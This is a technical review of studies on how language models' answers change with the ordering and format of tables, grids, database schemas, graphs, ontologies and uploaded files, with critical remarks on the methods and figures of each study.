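1. Start with one grid of numbers for the rows and another for the columns. Make every number positive by taking its exponential, then divide by the row totals and the column totals in turn until both add up to 1.
2. Blend the cells' embeddings accordingly. Token positions can't be fractions, so for these use the nearest real reordering.
3. Calculate how unlikely the model finds the correct answer. This loss, L, is the sum of −log P over the tokens of the answer, where P is the probability the model gives each token after the table, the question and the earlier tokens of the answer.
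4. Adjust the grids in the direction that increases L, and repeat.
5. After 20 rounds, convert both matrices to the nearest real reordering and ask the question with the table in that order.

The full objective adds a penalty for blending:

```
maximise  L − λ₁ H(D_r) − λ₂ H(D_c),   where H(D) = −Σ D_ij log D_ij
```

D_r and D_c are the matrices for rows and columns. H is zero for a real reordering and grows as the blend becomes more even. Without this penalty, the search could settle on a harmful blend that resembles no actual table. Dong and colleagues set both λ values to 10. A search takes about 10 seconds per question on one A100 GPU. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, so they could run it only on open models.

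The researchers tested ten models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The ten included Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and two related specialised models. The questions came from WikiTableQuestions, TATQA (financial tables) and FeTaQA (questions with free-form answers), and the tables averaged 10 to 12 rows and 4 or 5 columns. Gemini 2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the correct one, without seeing the table. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, the researchers used random orders and an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the most harmful orders and recombines them.

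| Model and dataset | Original | One random order | Worst of 20 random | Evolutionary search | Gradient search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WikiTableQuestions | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TATQA | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FeTaQA | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, WikiTableQuestions | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
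| Qwen2.5-14B, TATQA | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, FeTaQA | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, WikiTableQuestions | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 | – |
| GPT-4o, TATQA | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.56 | – |
| GPT-4o, FeTaQA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.75 | – |

(The paper's text says that a random order lowered Llama's TATQA score from 0.50 to 0.41. Those are the FeTaQA figures.)

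The gradient search found the most harmful orders for every open model on every dataset. Rearranging both rows and columns could lower scores much more than rearranging either alone. For Qwen2.5-14B on FeTaQA, the worst row order lowered the score by 0.02 and the worst column order by 0.05, but the worst combination lowered it by 0.19.

Most of the drop in scores comes from the first random order, though. On WikiTableQuestions, Llama's score fell by 0.15 with a random order and by another 0.09 with the search. A random order also lowered scores far more here than shuffling did in the *FREB-TQA* tests, even though GPT-4o is a much stronger model than GPT-3.5. Shuffling rows and columns together may explain part of the difference.

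A random order lowered Llama's score on WikiTableQuestions by about a third, and the worst of 20 orders lowered it to 0.29. If each shuffle spoiled a different third of the correct answers, hardly any would survive all 20, and the worst-order score would be close to 0. So unless the "worst" order was chosen using something other than the final score, Llama must have failed the same questions under almost any shuffle and answered the others correctly under nearly all of them. Some of the questions it failed may come from tables whose order carries meaning. Dong and colleagues keep one header row in place and filter the questions, but they don't describe a filter for tables with nested headers or grouped columns, which are common in financial reports. This would fit GPT-4o's loss of 0.28 on TATQA and only 0.04 on FeTaQA.

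A published example also suggests that output length may matter. Llama was asked which sports competition had the largest average attendance, and the correct one averaged 62,202. It answered correctly when the table was in its original order. When the table was reordered, it started copying out the rows, garbled several numbers, and stopped at "62" without naming the competition. The judge was right to mark this wrong, but the model seems to have found the right cell and then reached its output limit.

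### Worst case and average

The searched score and the random score measure different things:

```
average case = mean over questions of (mean score over all orders)
worst case   = mean over questions of (lowest score over all orders)
```

Suppose a model answers each question wrongly for one in every hundred orderings of the table. The same model's measured accuracy then depends on how testers choose the orderings. It is 99% if they choose one at random for each question. If they try 20 random orderings per question and count the worst result, it is about 82%, because 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. It is 0% if they search perfectly and find a bad ordering for every question.

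For a company whose tables arrive in no particular order, the relevant measure is average accuracy across orders. Worst-case accuracy matters if someone could arrange a table to mislead the model, or if a developer promises that order makes no difference. It is a poor estimate of everyday accuracy because it uses the worst order for each question separately, and no single way of sorting the tables would produce that score.

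Worst-case scores also depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched for orders that hurt the model. A better search might find even worse ones, so a good score doesn't prove that a model can handle every order. Keeping the lowest of 20 noisy results also lowers the score by chance, so the fair comparison is with the lowest score from 20 runs on the original table.

### Grids as text and as images

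Lo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, study tasks that depend on a grid when the model gets the grid as a single line of text. The text still contains every entry, but it no longer shows relations such as "directly below", so the model has to work them out. They call this problem serialisation friction.

The researchers trained two related models on each of three tasks and compared them. GLM-4-9B reads the grid as text, row by row in nested brackets. Glyph, which connects a GLM model to a component that processes images, receives a picture of the grid. Both models answer in text, and an answer counts as correct only if the entire grid is right.

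The first task is to transpose a matrix of numbers. When models were trained separately for each matrix size, their accuracy with text input fell from 92.7% on 12×12 matrices to 0.8% on 20×20 ones. With image input, accuracy was still 90.8% at 20×20.

Scoring whole grids makes the fall in accuracy look more abrupt than it is. If errors occurred independently in each entry, 92.7% accuracy on 144-entry grids would mean that the model got 99.95% of entries right, and 0.8% on 400-entry grids would mean 98.8%. The error rate per entry would have risen from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 80. That is still a large increase, and the rate at 400 entries would be about 50 times the rate from images of grids that size.

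The second task is Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. When an 8×8 grid is written as text, a cell's left and right neighbours are next to it, but those directly above and below are eight cells away. Accuracy fell from 86.5% on 4×4 grids to 46.6% on 8×8 grids when the input was text, but stayed above 99.7% when it was an image.

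The third is LU decomposition, which splits a matrix into one with zeros above the diagonal and one with zeros below it:

```
[2 1]   [1 0]   [2 1]
[4 5] = [2 1] × [0 3]
```

The task takes several steps, each using the results of the last. After training on 3×3 matrices, both models were nearly perfect at that size (99.8% with text and 98.3% with images). On 4×4 matrices, accuracy fell to 15.3% with text and 88.4% with images. But after training on 4×4 matrices, the models were much closer on 5×5 matrices, at 61.5% with text and 69.0% with images.

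When trained on a mixture of matrix sizes, the text model scored below 1% on every size, including 3×3. The text format is unlikely to be the cause, since the same model had almost mastered 3×3 matrices from text when it trained on them alone. The mixed training run may simply have failed, because it used reinforcement learning, which teaches little if the model hardly ever produces a correct answer to reward.

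### What the image control shows

To check whether Glyph is simply better at these tasks than GLM-4-9B, Lo and colleagues drew the one-dimensional text of each matrix as an image, with lines wrapping at the edge. Glyph then did worse at transposition than GLM-4-9B did from ordinary text, at every matrix size. Glyph did best when the matrix was drawn as a grid. So images alone don't explain its advantage, and layout clearly affects its performance. However, wrapping also puts unrelated numbers directly above one another, so the image may have been misleading as well as less helpful.

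A smaller check with two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models gave a similar pattern. After training on mixed sizes, accuracy at transposing matrices fell from 97.3% on 4×4 to 0% on 8×8 when the input was text, but only from 100% to 97.6% when it was an image. This comparison is less even because the text model was a base model and the image model was instruction-tuned.

The main comparison also changes more than the layout, because the two models receive their input through different components, which were trained differently beforehand and divide up the content differently. All the models are small, and the tasks are artificial. These results don't predict how a leading model of December 2026 would do, especially one that can transpose a matrix with a line of code.

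### Position, layout or counting

Three explanations fit at least some of these results: a model may favour certain positions, need the visual layout, or miscount when finding the right cell.

*FREB-TQA* comes closest to isolating the effect of position because it moves only the row with the answer. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the difference between having that row at the top and at the bottom was under 3 points on average. Transposing the table caused much larger losses in the same tests, which position bias can't explain.

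The image control isolates layout only for a model that sees images. A text model has no visual layout, only a sequence in which some related cells are far apart. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (2025) supports the idea that this matters. It adds a component that encodes the table's structure separately, and the resulting system kept more of its answers after a shuffle than models that had only the text.

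Difficulty with counting best explains the errors in transposition. To write the entry in row 15 and column 18 of the result, the model has to find the 15th number in the 18th row of the original. If counting is the problem, errors should increase with the row and column numbers, and Lo and colleagues found that they were concentrated in the lower right of the matrix. In the Game of Life, where each cell's next state depends on its neighbours, the errors were spread out. But the model also writes the lower right of the matrix last, so an earlier mistake could produce some of the same pattern.

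A direct test would keep the text one-dimensional but label every number with its row and column, so the model would no longer need to count. If accuracy recovered on 20×20 matrices, counting was the main difficulty. If it didn't, the distance between related entries would be the more likely cause. But the labels would also make the text longer, so the test would need a third version with equally long labels that carry no information.

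## Database schemas and graphs described in different ways

Many databases are too large to paste into a prompt. Instead, the model gets the schema, which describes the tables and their columns, and translates the user's question into a query that the database runs. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL.

Changing the notation used to describe a database schema leaves the correct query the same, while changing the schema itself means the model has to write a different query. Papers often describe both as sensitivity to "schema representation", but a model could handle one well and the other badly.

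### One schema in three notations

The usual way to describe the two-table version of the staff list is with the `CREATE TABLE` statements that would set it up:

```
CREATE TABLE posts (
  name TEXT PRIMARY KEY,
  department TEXT
);
CREATE TABLE pay (
  name TEXT PRIMARY KEY,
  salary INTEGER,
  FOREIGN KEY (name) REFERENCES posts(name)
);
```

A primary key is a column whose value identifies each row, and a foreign key is a column that refers to a row in another table.

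M-Schema, a notation from *A Preview of XiYan-SQL* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), lists each column with its details in brackets:

```
[DB_ID] staff
[Schema]
# Table: posts
[
(name:TEXT, Primary Key, Examples: [Ana, Ben, Chi]),
(department:TEXT, Examples: [Sales, Legal])
]
# Table: pay
[
(name:TEXT, Primary Key, Examples: [Ana, Ben, Chi]),
(salary:INTEGER, Examples: [41, 52, 47])
]
[Foreign keys]
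pay.name=posts.name
```

And here it is in JSON:

```
{"tables": {
  "posts": {
    "columns": {"name": "TEXT", "department": "TEXT"},
    "keys": {"primary_key": ["name"]},
    "foreign_keys": {}},
  "pay": {
    "columns": {"name": "TEXT", "salary": "INTEGER"},
    "keys": {"primary_key": ["name"]},
    "foreign_keys": {"name": {"referenced_table": "posts",
                              "referenced_column": "name"}}}}}
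```

All three versions have the same tables, columns, types and keys, but only M-Schema has example values. Suppose someone asks who works in the legal department. With the other two versions, the model has to guess whether the column contains "Legal", "legal" or "LEGAL", and a wrong guess gives a valid query that finds nobody. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026) reports this kind of error in queries that looked for "clip" in a database that had "Clip".

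Gao and colleagues found that models did better with M-Schema than with `CREATE TABLE` statements. They attribute this to the statements' lack of descriptions and example values, so the advantage comes at least partly from extra information. *ReToolSQL* (2026) adds each column's number of missing values, minimum, average, maximum and most frequent values. It attributes M-Schema's advantage to types and foreign keys as well, but `CREATE TABLE` statements can include both. A fair test of the notation would add the same descriptions and example values to the SQL version as comments.

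### Tests of schema notation

Dönder, Hommel and colleagues (2025), in *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger*, compared six schema formats. They didn't compare the accuracy of the resulting queries. They tested schema linking, which means picking out the tables and columns that a question needs. Recall is the share of the needed columns that the model picked, precision is the share of the picked columns that the question needed, and F1 combines the two:

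```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

These are GPT-4o's results for columns, in percent. MAC-Schema is the format from which Gao and colleagues developed M-Schema.

| Format | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `CREATE TABLE` | 75.5 | 86.9 | 82.5 |
| MAC-Schema | 78.1 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| M-Schema | 75.5 | 87.1 | 80.9 |
| JSON | 74.9 | 87.2 | 80.6 |
| One line per table | 74.9 | 86.9 | 80.4 |
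| Python code | 70.7 | 87.2 | 78.1 |

The first row contains a mistake, because its precision and recall give an F1 of 80.8. A precision of 78.5 would give 82.5, so one digit may be a misprint.

GPT-4o found the needed columns about equally often in every format (recall barely changed), but the number of unnecessary columns it added varied. Adding an unnecessary column is usually a less serious error than missing a needed one, since the query can be written without the extra column but not without the needed one.

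The formats also differ in content. In the paper's example, a bank database has a column called "A11". The MAC-Schema version describes it as the average salary. The other five give only its name and type, except that M-Schema adds example values. Only the MAC-Schema version would let someone who had never seen the database connect a question about average salaries with A11.

Dönder and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to these formats suggests models "rely more on surface understanding than deep reasoning about database structures". Their comparison of formats provides little support for that conclusion, because it is a single run in which recall stayed within 0.3 points across formats and some formats included information that others lacked.

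McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, measured whether the models' SQL queries returned the right results. Of the study's 9,649 trials, 8,401 tested SQL generation with 100 questions about a retail database of 24 tables. McMillan compared schemas written in YAML (an indented notation common in configuration files), Markdown, JSON and a compact format based on TOON. In this comparison, the models worked as agents that searched schema files for what they needed, instead of having the schema in the prompt.

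| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON | Spread (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 84% | 88% | 83% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78% | 78% | 76% | 76% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 79% | 75% | 74% | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73% | 80% | 79% | 70% | 10.2 |
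| Kimi K2 | 82% | 71% | 77% | 71% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60% | 72% | 59% | 61% | 13.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 71% | 51% | 63% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 49% | 45% | 48% | 9.8 |
| Average | 75.4% | 74.9% | 72.3% | 72.3% | |

Across all models, the formats did not differ significantly (p = 0.484), but the test was unpaired and could have missed small differences. Averaging also hides opposite effects in individual models, since DeepSeek V3.2 did worse with YAML than with Markdown, while Kimi K2 did better.

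Some of the spreads for individual models are probably noise, because McMillan ran each question only once per format. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 75%, chance alone would produce an expected spread of up to 8.9 points among four equally good formats. The three strongest models have spreads below this. Llama 4 Maverick's 20-point spread is much harder to explain by chance.

*Notation Matters* wrongly cites this study for format effects of −7.7% to +2.7% in individual models. Those figures are averages over groups of models, and they compare models that search files as agents to models that have the whole schema in the prompt. The open models did 7.7 points worse as agents, and a group of commercial models did 2.7 points better.

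The models had to search for the schema, so the format could also affect how easily they found it. The TOON files were about 25% smaller than the YAML files, yet the models used 38% more tokens with them on average. In the worst case, from a separate test with larger schemas, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches with TOON and 3 with YAML. It tried search patterns from SQL, JSON and YAML before finding one that worked.

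McMillan also found that format can change an answer without making it wrong. "Customer state" could mean the state where a customer lives or the state in a transaction's address. With Markdown, 72% of the models followed one of these readings, compared with 33% with YAML. The scoring accepted any valid reading, so this difference doesn't appear in the accuracy figures.

### One set of facts in ten schemas

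Kanchinadam and colleagues studied schema changes. Their main example is a social media service with accounts, channels, live streams and clips. They started from a single conceptual model of the service, called an entity-relationship model. A program generated ten schemas from this model and filled each with the same facts.

The schemas differ in three main ways:

- Streamers are a kind of creator, and creators are a kind of account. One schema can keep them all in a single table with a column for the type. Another can give each kind its own table, and a query then has to join several of them.
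- A tag can have several aliases. These can go in a list inside the tag's row or in a table of their own.
- Each clip can come from a live stream. The clip's row can contain the stream's number, or a separate table can list the pairs of clips and streams.

The researchers gave each model the `CREATE TABLE` statements and one of 15 questions, and asked for a query that returned as few columns as possible. They ran the queries, sorted the rows, and checked whether the results from each pair of schemas matched. They then repeated the experiment with a retail database. The average agreement between schemas was:

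| Model | Social media | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The social media test used Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the retail test used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agreement was higher in the retail test, but its questions were also less ambiguous, so the difference doesn't show how much the models had improved. All of these models are behind the best ones of December 2026.

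### Live streams with no clips

One question is how many clips came from each live stream. Suppose there are three streams, with two clips from stream 1, one from stream 2, and none from stream 3.

In one schema, a separate table lists which clip came from which stream. Claude counted the rows in that table. In simplified form, the query is:

```
SELECT stream_id, COUNT(*)
FROM clip_sources
GROUP BY stream_id;
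```

Stream 3 has no clips, so it has no row in `clip_sources` and doesn't appear in the result. In another schema, the number of the stream is in the clips table. There, Claude started from the list of streams:

```
SELECT s.id, COUNT(c.id)
FROM live_streams s
LEFT JOIN clips c ON c.stream_id = s.id
GROUP BY s.id;
```

A left join keeps every row of the first table, even if nothing in the second matches it. The results are therefore different:

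| Stream | First schema | Second schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | missing | 0 |

The first schema also lists the live streams, so a query could have included those with zero clips by adding a join that the shorter query avoids. The word "each" favours including them, but someone who wants to know which streams produced clips might prefer to leave them out. So the disagreement comes partly from the schema and partly from the question, which is unclear about whether to include them.

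Other disagreements were plain errors. One schema kept live streams in the same table as other live content. Claude forgot to filter by type and returned about 2,000 extra records. When asked who had hosted the most streams, Gemini ranked an empty value first, with 2,000 streams, because the other live content had no host. In a third case, a schema had no separate table for creators. The query used the table of streamers instead and returned 1,480 rows, while the same question in another schema returned 2,843.

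### How much of the disagreement comes from the schema

These examples show that the schema can cause errors, but the agreement figures don't measure how often it does.

Agreement is not accuracy. A model that returned an empty result for every question would agree with itself perfectly. Low agreement can also come from ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model has a 66% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the schema, and never makes the same mistake twice. Two of its answers match only if both are right:

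```
0.66 × 0.66 = 0.436
```

This is GPT's agreement on the social media data, and in this example the schema has no effect at all.

Repeated runs would separate the two explanations, but Kanchinadam and colleagues asked each question only once per schema. Their charts show near-perfect agreement between each schema and itself, but this compares a result with the very same result. It says nothing about whether the model would write the same query again. One example suggests that it might not. For a question about subscribers, the relevant tables had the same structure in two of the schemas, yet DeepSeek wrote a correct query for one and a wrong query for the other. (The rest of the two schemas differed, so this wasn't an exact repeat.)

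The wording of the questions also matters. Seven of the 15 social media questions ask for a count for each creator, stream or similar item, and most of these don't specify whether to include zeros. Another seven ask for a "top 50" or the 50 largest without a rule for breaking ties, so two correct queries could return different people in fiftieth place. Most of the retail questions do have such a rule. Ties can't be a large problem everywhere, because Gemini's answers were almost perfectly consistent on several of the seven social media questions without one. One of those seven asks for the top 50 creators with content that has three or more tags but doesn't specify how to rank them.

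Two queries that mean different things can also give the same result on a particular database, so some of the matches may be coincidences.

The ten databases contain the same facts, but the ten prompts contain different information because they include only the `CREATE TABLE` statements. If live streams have their own table, its name appears in the prompt, but if they share a table with other content, the prompt shows a column called `type` without the value that marks a live stream. The model then has to guess that value, as with "Legal".

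In a second retail experiment, the researchers added the entity-relationship model to the prompt, along with a description of how they had turned it into tables. Disagreement fell from about 28%, averaged over the four models, to about 10%. Missing information therefore seems to have caused much of the original disagreement. The rest could come from chance or the difficulty of the queries.

Two other studies compare how well models do with different schemas, which is closer to what a user needs to know. *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (2026) tested models on three schemas for one database. The standard deviation of the scores was 5.3% of the mean for GPT-4o and 13.4% for Qwen2.5. The study advises against too much normalisation, which means splitting data into more tables so that each fact appears only once. However, the schema that it labels as the most normalised had better results.

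*Exploring Database Normalization Effects on SQL Generation* (2025) found that models generally did better with normalised schemas in its more realistic setting, especially on questions that need sums or counts. This makes sense if the other schemas repeat facts. For example, if every employee's row includes the department's budget, a query that sums the budget column counts the same budget many times. Results like these have led some researchers to propose redesigning databases for language models, as in *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026).

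### Graphs written as text

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges, such as people and their friendships. Like a table, it has no natural order as text. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk Like a Graph*, compared nine ways of writing one down. Take a graph with four nodes and four edges. The "adjacency" encoding lists the edges:

```
The edges in G are: (0, 1) (0, 3) (1, 2) (1, 3).
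```

The "incident" encoding lists the neighbours of each node:

```
Node 0 is connected to nodes 1, 3.
Node 1 is connected to nodes 0, 2, 3.
Node 2 is connected to node 1.
Node 3 is connected to nodes 0, 1.
```

Other encodings replace the numbers with names, as in "James and Robert are friends."

When Google's PaLM 62B had to list all the neighbours of a node, it got 19.8% right with the adjacency encoding, 53.8% with the incident encoding and 4.0% with the friendship encoding. The first two contain the same information, but the incident encoding puts the whole answer on one line, while the adjacency encoding spreads it over the list. When the question was whether two given nodes were connected, adjacency did better than incident (45.8% against 39.6%), but both scored below the 54% that always answering no would have achieved.

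The names of the nodes mattered as well. When the prompt included solved examples with reasoning, PaLM counted a node's neighbours correctly 71% of the time with the adjacency encoding and 75% with the incident encoding, both of which number the nodes. With the seven encodings that use names or letters instead, it was correct 15% to 18% of the time. Those seven also describe the edges differently, so the node names may not be the only reason for the gap.

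PaLM is long out of date, and the nine encodings change several things at once. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) separates three of them: the node labels, the structure of the description, and its syntax. Changing the structure changes the work needed to find a node's neighbours. If the edges are sorted, most of a node's neighbours appear together, but in a shuffled list the model has to go through every edge to find them. Changing only the syntax, for example from a plain list of edges to JSON, leaves the work the same.

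One study tested six open models on 49 tasks with 100 graphs each. The largest, gpt-oss-120B, scored about 88% whether the edges were in plain text, JSON or code for NetworkX, a Python library. It did worse only with code for another library, PyG. Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically on graph problems were the most sensitive to syntax. Their scores varied more than those of the general models they were based on, although PyG accounted for most of this.

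In one task, the nodes fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups, and the model has to find a matching between them. The training benchmark always numbered one group first, so nodes 1 to 5 might be one group and 6 to 12 the other. A model could guess the groups from the numbers without looking at the edges. When Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes at random, the trained models did worse. This is clearer evidence of surface processing than most format tests provide, because the researchers identified a feature the models could have used and then removed it.

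In *GRAIN*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same graphs with different node names, presented either as standard problems or as realistic stories. A program filled in fixed templates, so every version described the same graph. Closed models mostly kept their overall accuracy, though their results varied unpredictably with the naming scheme. Open models got much worse with unusual names and with stories.

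### Ontologies and missing names

An ontology formally describes the kinds of things in a domain and the properties they can have. It acts like a schema for a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. SPARQL is the standard query language for many of these databases.

Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, had eight models from the Qwen3 family write SPARQL queries for an archive of brain scans. They described its ontology in eight ways and asked 21 questions. These are the best results for each description:

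| Description of the ontology | Accuracy | Prompt tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 100% | 17,600 |
| Without comments and labels | 81% | 7,600 |
| Compact, with types | 71% | 1,900 |
| Compact, grouped | 67% | 1,900 |
| Compact | 62% | 1,700 |
| List of single facts | 48% | 4,100 |
| Dictionary with generic names | 19% | 5,700 |
| Graph with anonymous names | 5% | 3,800 |

The paper's text gives the lowest score as 10%, but its results table gives 5%, which is one question out of 21. According to the text, the model and prompt also stayed the same, but the two lowest scores come from different models than the highest. The difference in models doesn't exaggerate the gap, because each score is the best that any combination of model, prompt and temperature achieved. The model that got 100% with the complete ontology therefore got at most 5% with the last one.

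The 95-point difference can't be attributed to format alone, because none of the comparisons changes only the notation. In the complete version, a property called `hasHandedness` has a comment that lists its possible values, such as "Right" and "Left". Removing the comments removes those values. The last two versions also replace property names with generic ones, so not even an expert could tell which property records handedness. The compact versions leave out further details. The study therefore measures how much models need names and explanations. Fitch and Kurtz also revised the ontology, the instructions and the questions together until the system worked well, which gives the complete version an advantage.

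The same paper also compares schemas more directly. A program converted the archive into two SQL databases. One had a conventional design, with a column for each property. The other used three-column tables in which each row held one fact as an entity, a property and a value. With comments in the schema, the best models answered 12 of the 21 questions using the first design and 11 using the second. Without comments, they answered 9 and 2. The three-column design stores property names in the data, not in the column headings, so without comments the model probably never received them.

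## Complete systems that read files, write queries and call tools

In most of the tests so far, the researchers wrote the prompt and knew exactly what text the model received, but someone who uploads a spreadsheet to a commercial service usually doesn't. A parser may extract the text first, a splitter may cut it into pieces, or code running in an isolated sandbox may load the file as a table. If the answer changes with the file type, any of these components could be the cause.

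### What services do with an uploaded file

OpenAI's *File inputs* describes how the company's programming interface processes different file types. It extracts the text from plain text, Markdown and JSON files. For CSV files and Excel workbooks, it takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds header information and a model-written summary. If the staff list had 5,000 rows and the best-paid person were in row 3,000, that row could reach the model from a JSON file but not from a CSV file.

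OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that the company's product for large organisations passes JSON, Markdown and plain text files to the model as text, but sends spreadsheets, including CSV files, to a Python program. If a user asks for a translation of a CSV file with ten rows, the system tries to use a Python library, which is less accurate than letting the model translate. A table of transactions in a JSON file has the opposite problem, because the system treats it as plain text unless the user asks for Python.

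Other companies handle files differently. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini models receive every document other than a PDF as normal text. Anthropic's *Files API* lets the developer either pass a CSV file to the model as text or send it to a tool that runs code. Alibaba Cloud's *Long context (Qwen-Long)* explains that the service parses the file after the upload, and the developer then refers to it by an identifier. So "we gave the model a CSV file" can mean several things.

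### Four document services

Zhang and colleagues used the files they had generated from a neutral record, as described earlier, to test four complete services. These services ran on GPT-4o (OpenAI), Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) and Qwen-Long (Alibaba), all much weaker than the best models of December 2026. OpenAI's service used a code sandbox to extract the contents of the files.

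The study used four datasets. MedQA contains questions from US medical licensing exams, and Construct contains patient records that the researchers compiled from public data. DiscrimEval contains decisions about people and is designed to reveal discrimination. Credit Card contains records of bank clients in Taiwan, and the task is to predict who will default. The researchers took 250 cases from each dataset and uploaded every case as TXT, Markdown, JSON and CSV. They ran each test three times at temperature zero, for a total of 48,000 runs.

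They checked three things:

- **Decision.** The service should reach the same decision from all four formats.
- **Evidence.** The service also had to list up to ten facts in support of its decision. A program sorted these into categories such as age or symptom, and at least 30% of the categories from two formats combined had to appear in both. If one answer cites age, sex and a symptom and another cites age and occupation, they share one category out of four (25%) and fail.
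- **Stability.** If three runs agree in one format, they should also agree in the others.

On average, the decision differed between at least two formats in 41.33% of cases. The figures for each service and dataset, in percent, were:

| Dataset | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 65.9 | 76.4 | 17.4 | 42.0 |
| Construct | 29.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 57.2 |
| DiscrimEval | 17.1 | 8.8 | 12.3 | 21.7 |
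| Credit Card | 52.9 | 25.5 | 91.6 | 77.1 |

CSV caused much of the disagreement. Here is how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the same case was supplied as CSV instead of TXT, with the share of decisions that changed in brackets.

| Dataset | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | −52.3 (65.7%) | −25.2 (74.3%) | −1.2 (14.2%) | +1.6 (20.1%) |
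| Construct | −28.8 (29.8%) | −11.6 (22.9%) | −3.8 (13.9%) | −56.0 (56.0%) |

(The paper's abstract gives the largest loss as 53.63 points, but its results contain this loss of 56.00.)

As in the earlier tests, many answers could change even when accuracy stayed similar. On MedQA, Anthropic's service scored 55.43% with Markdown and 57.16% with JSON, but it gave different answers to 16.14% of the questions, including changes from one wrong option to another.

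The listed evidence differed in 25.14% of cases. The decision also differed in 63.56% of those, compared with 41.33% of all cases, so changes in evidence and decision tend to go together. In one example, Google's service received the record of a 50-year-old married man. It predicted default with 80% confidence when given the Markdown file, citing a late payment and the outstanding balance. When given the JSON file, it predicted no default with 95% confidence, and its listed evidence now included his age, sex and marital status. The listed evidence is part of the model's output, though, and may not be what produced the decision.

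Zhang and colleagues also report that CSV can widen the gaps between demographic groups, with a disparity score of up to 2.00. The score is a format's gap minus the average gap over all formats, divided by the standard deviation. It doesn't measure how wide the gap is, because even a tiny difference gives the maximum score if the other formats all have the same gap. With four formats the maximum should be about 1.73, so 2.00 may be a mistake.

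### Parsing failures and variation between runs

Four runs on the same TXT file would show how much of the disagreement comes from variation between runs, but the study doesn't include this comparison. Its majority-voting test gives a rough estimate. The researchers ran each file three times and kept the most common decision, which should remove some of the variation. On MedQA and Construct, disagreement between formats fell by 7.08 points, from about 44% to 37%. Variation between runs therefore accounts for perhaps a sixth of the disagreement, or somewhat more, since three votes can't remove all of that variation.

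The published figures for OpenAI's service on Construct suggest a different kind of failure. The three runs agreed in over 95% of cases with TXT, Markdown and JSON but in only 14% with CSV. When three runs disagree, at most two of them can be right, so the highest possible accuracy with CSV is:

```
0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 2/3 = 0.713
```

The actual accuracy was 69.93%, so in nearly all the cases where the runs disagreed, two must have been right and one wrong. Independent errors would be less evenly distributed. With a 70% chance of being right in each run, all three would be right in 34% of cases (0.7³). More likely, one of the three rounds failed for most of the cases, which could happen if the service had temporary trouble loading CSV files. But voting should then have removed nearly all the disagreement, and it removed less than half (13.73 points of 29.47). Either the votes came from other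 runs or one of the figures is wrong.

There are other reasons to suspect the file handling. When Li and colleagues put long tables directly into GPT-4o's prompt, CSV scored only 1.2 points below Markdown, compared with a loss of 52.3 points here. Google's guide describes passing such files to the model as plain text, and Google's service lost very little with CSV on either dataset. But the service's decisions on credit records still differed between formats 91.6% of the time, so reading files as text doesn't guarantee consistency. The researchers also had to drop Excel files because Google's service returned parsing errors. If a parser lost half a record without reporting an error, the resulting wrong answers would look like the model's fault.

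The evidence doesn't allow a precise split between parsing and the model. Zhang and colleagues leave separating the stages to future work.

### What voting and routing fixed

The second remedy in the study, format routing, converts every file to the format that worked best for that service and task in earlier tests. It lowered disagreement between formats by 44.21 points on average, compared with 7.08 for voting.

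Routing removed practically all the disagreement between formats, as it was almost bound to, because it turns all four versions into the same Markdown file. Voting likewise removed every difference in stability, because a vote leaves one decision per case. Accuracy is a better measure of what routing achieved. Converting Construct files from CSV to Markdown takes little effort, and it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's service from 69.93% to 98.67%.

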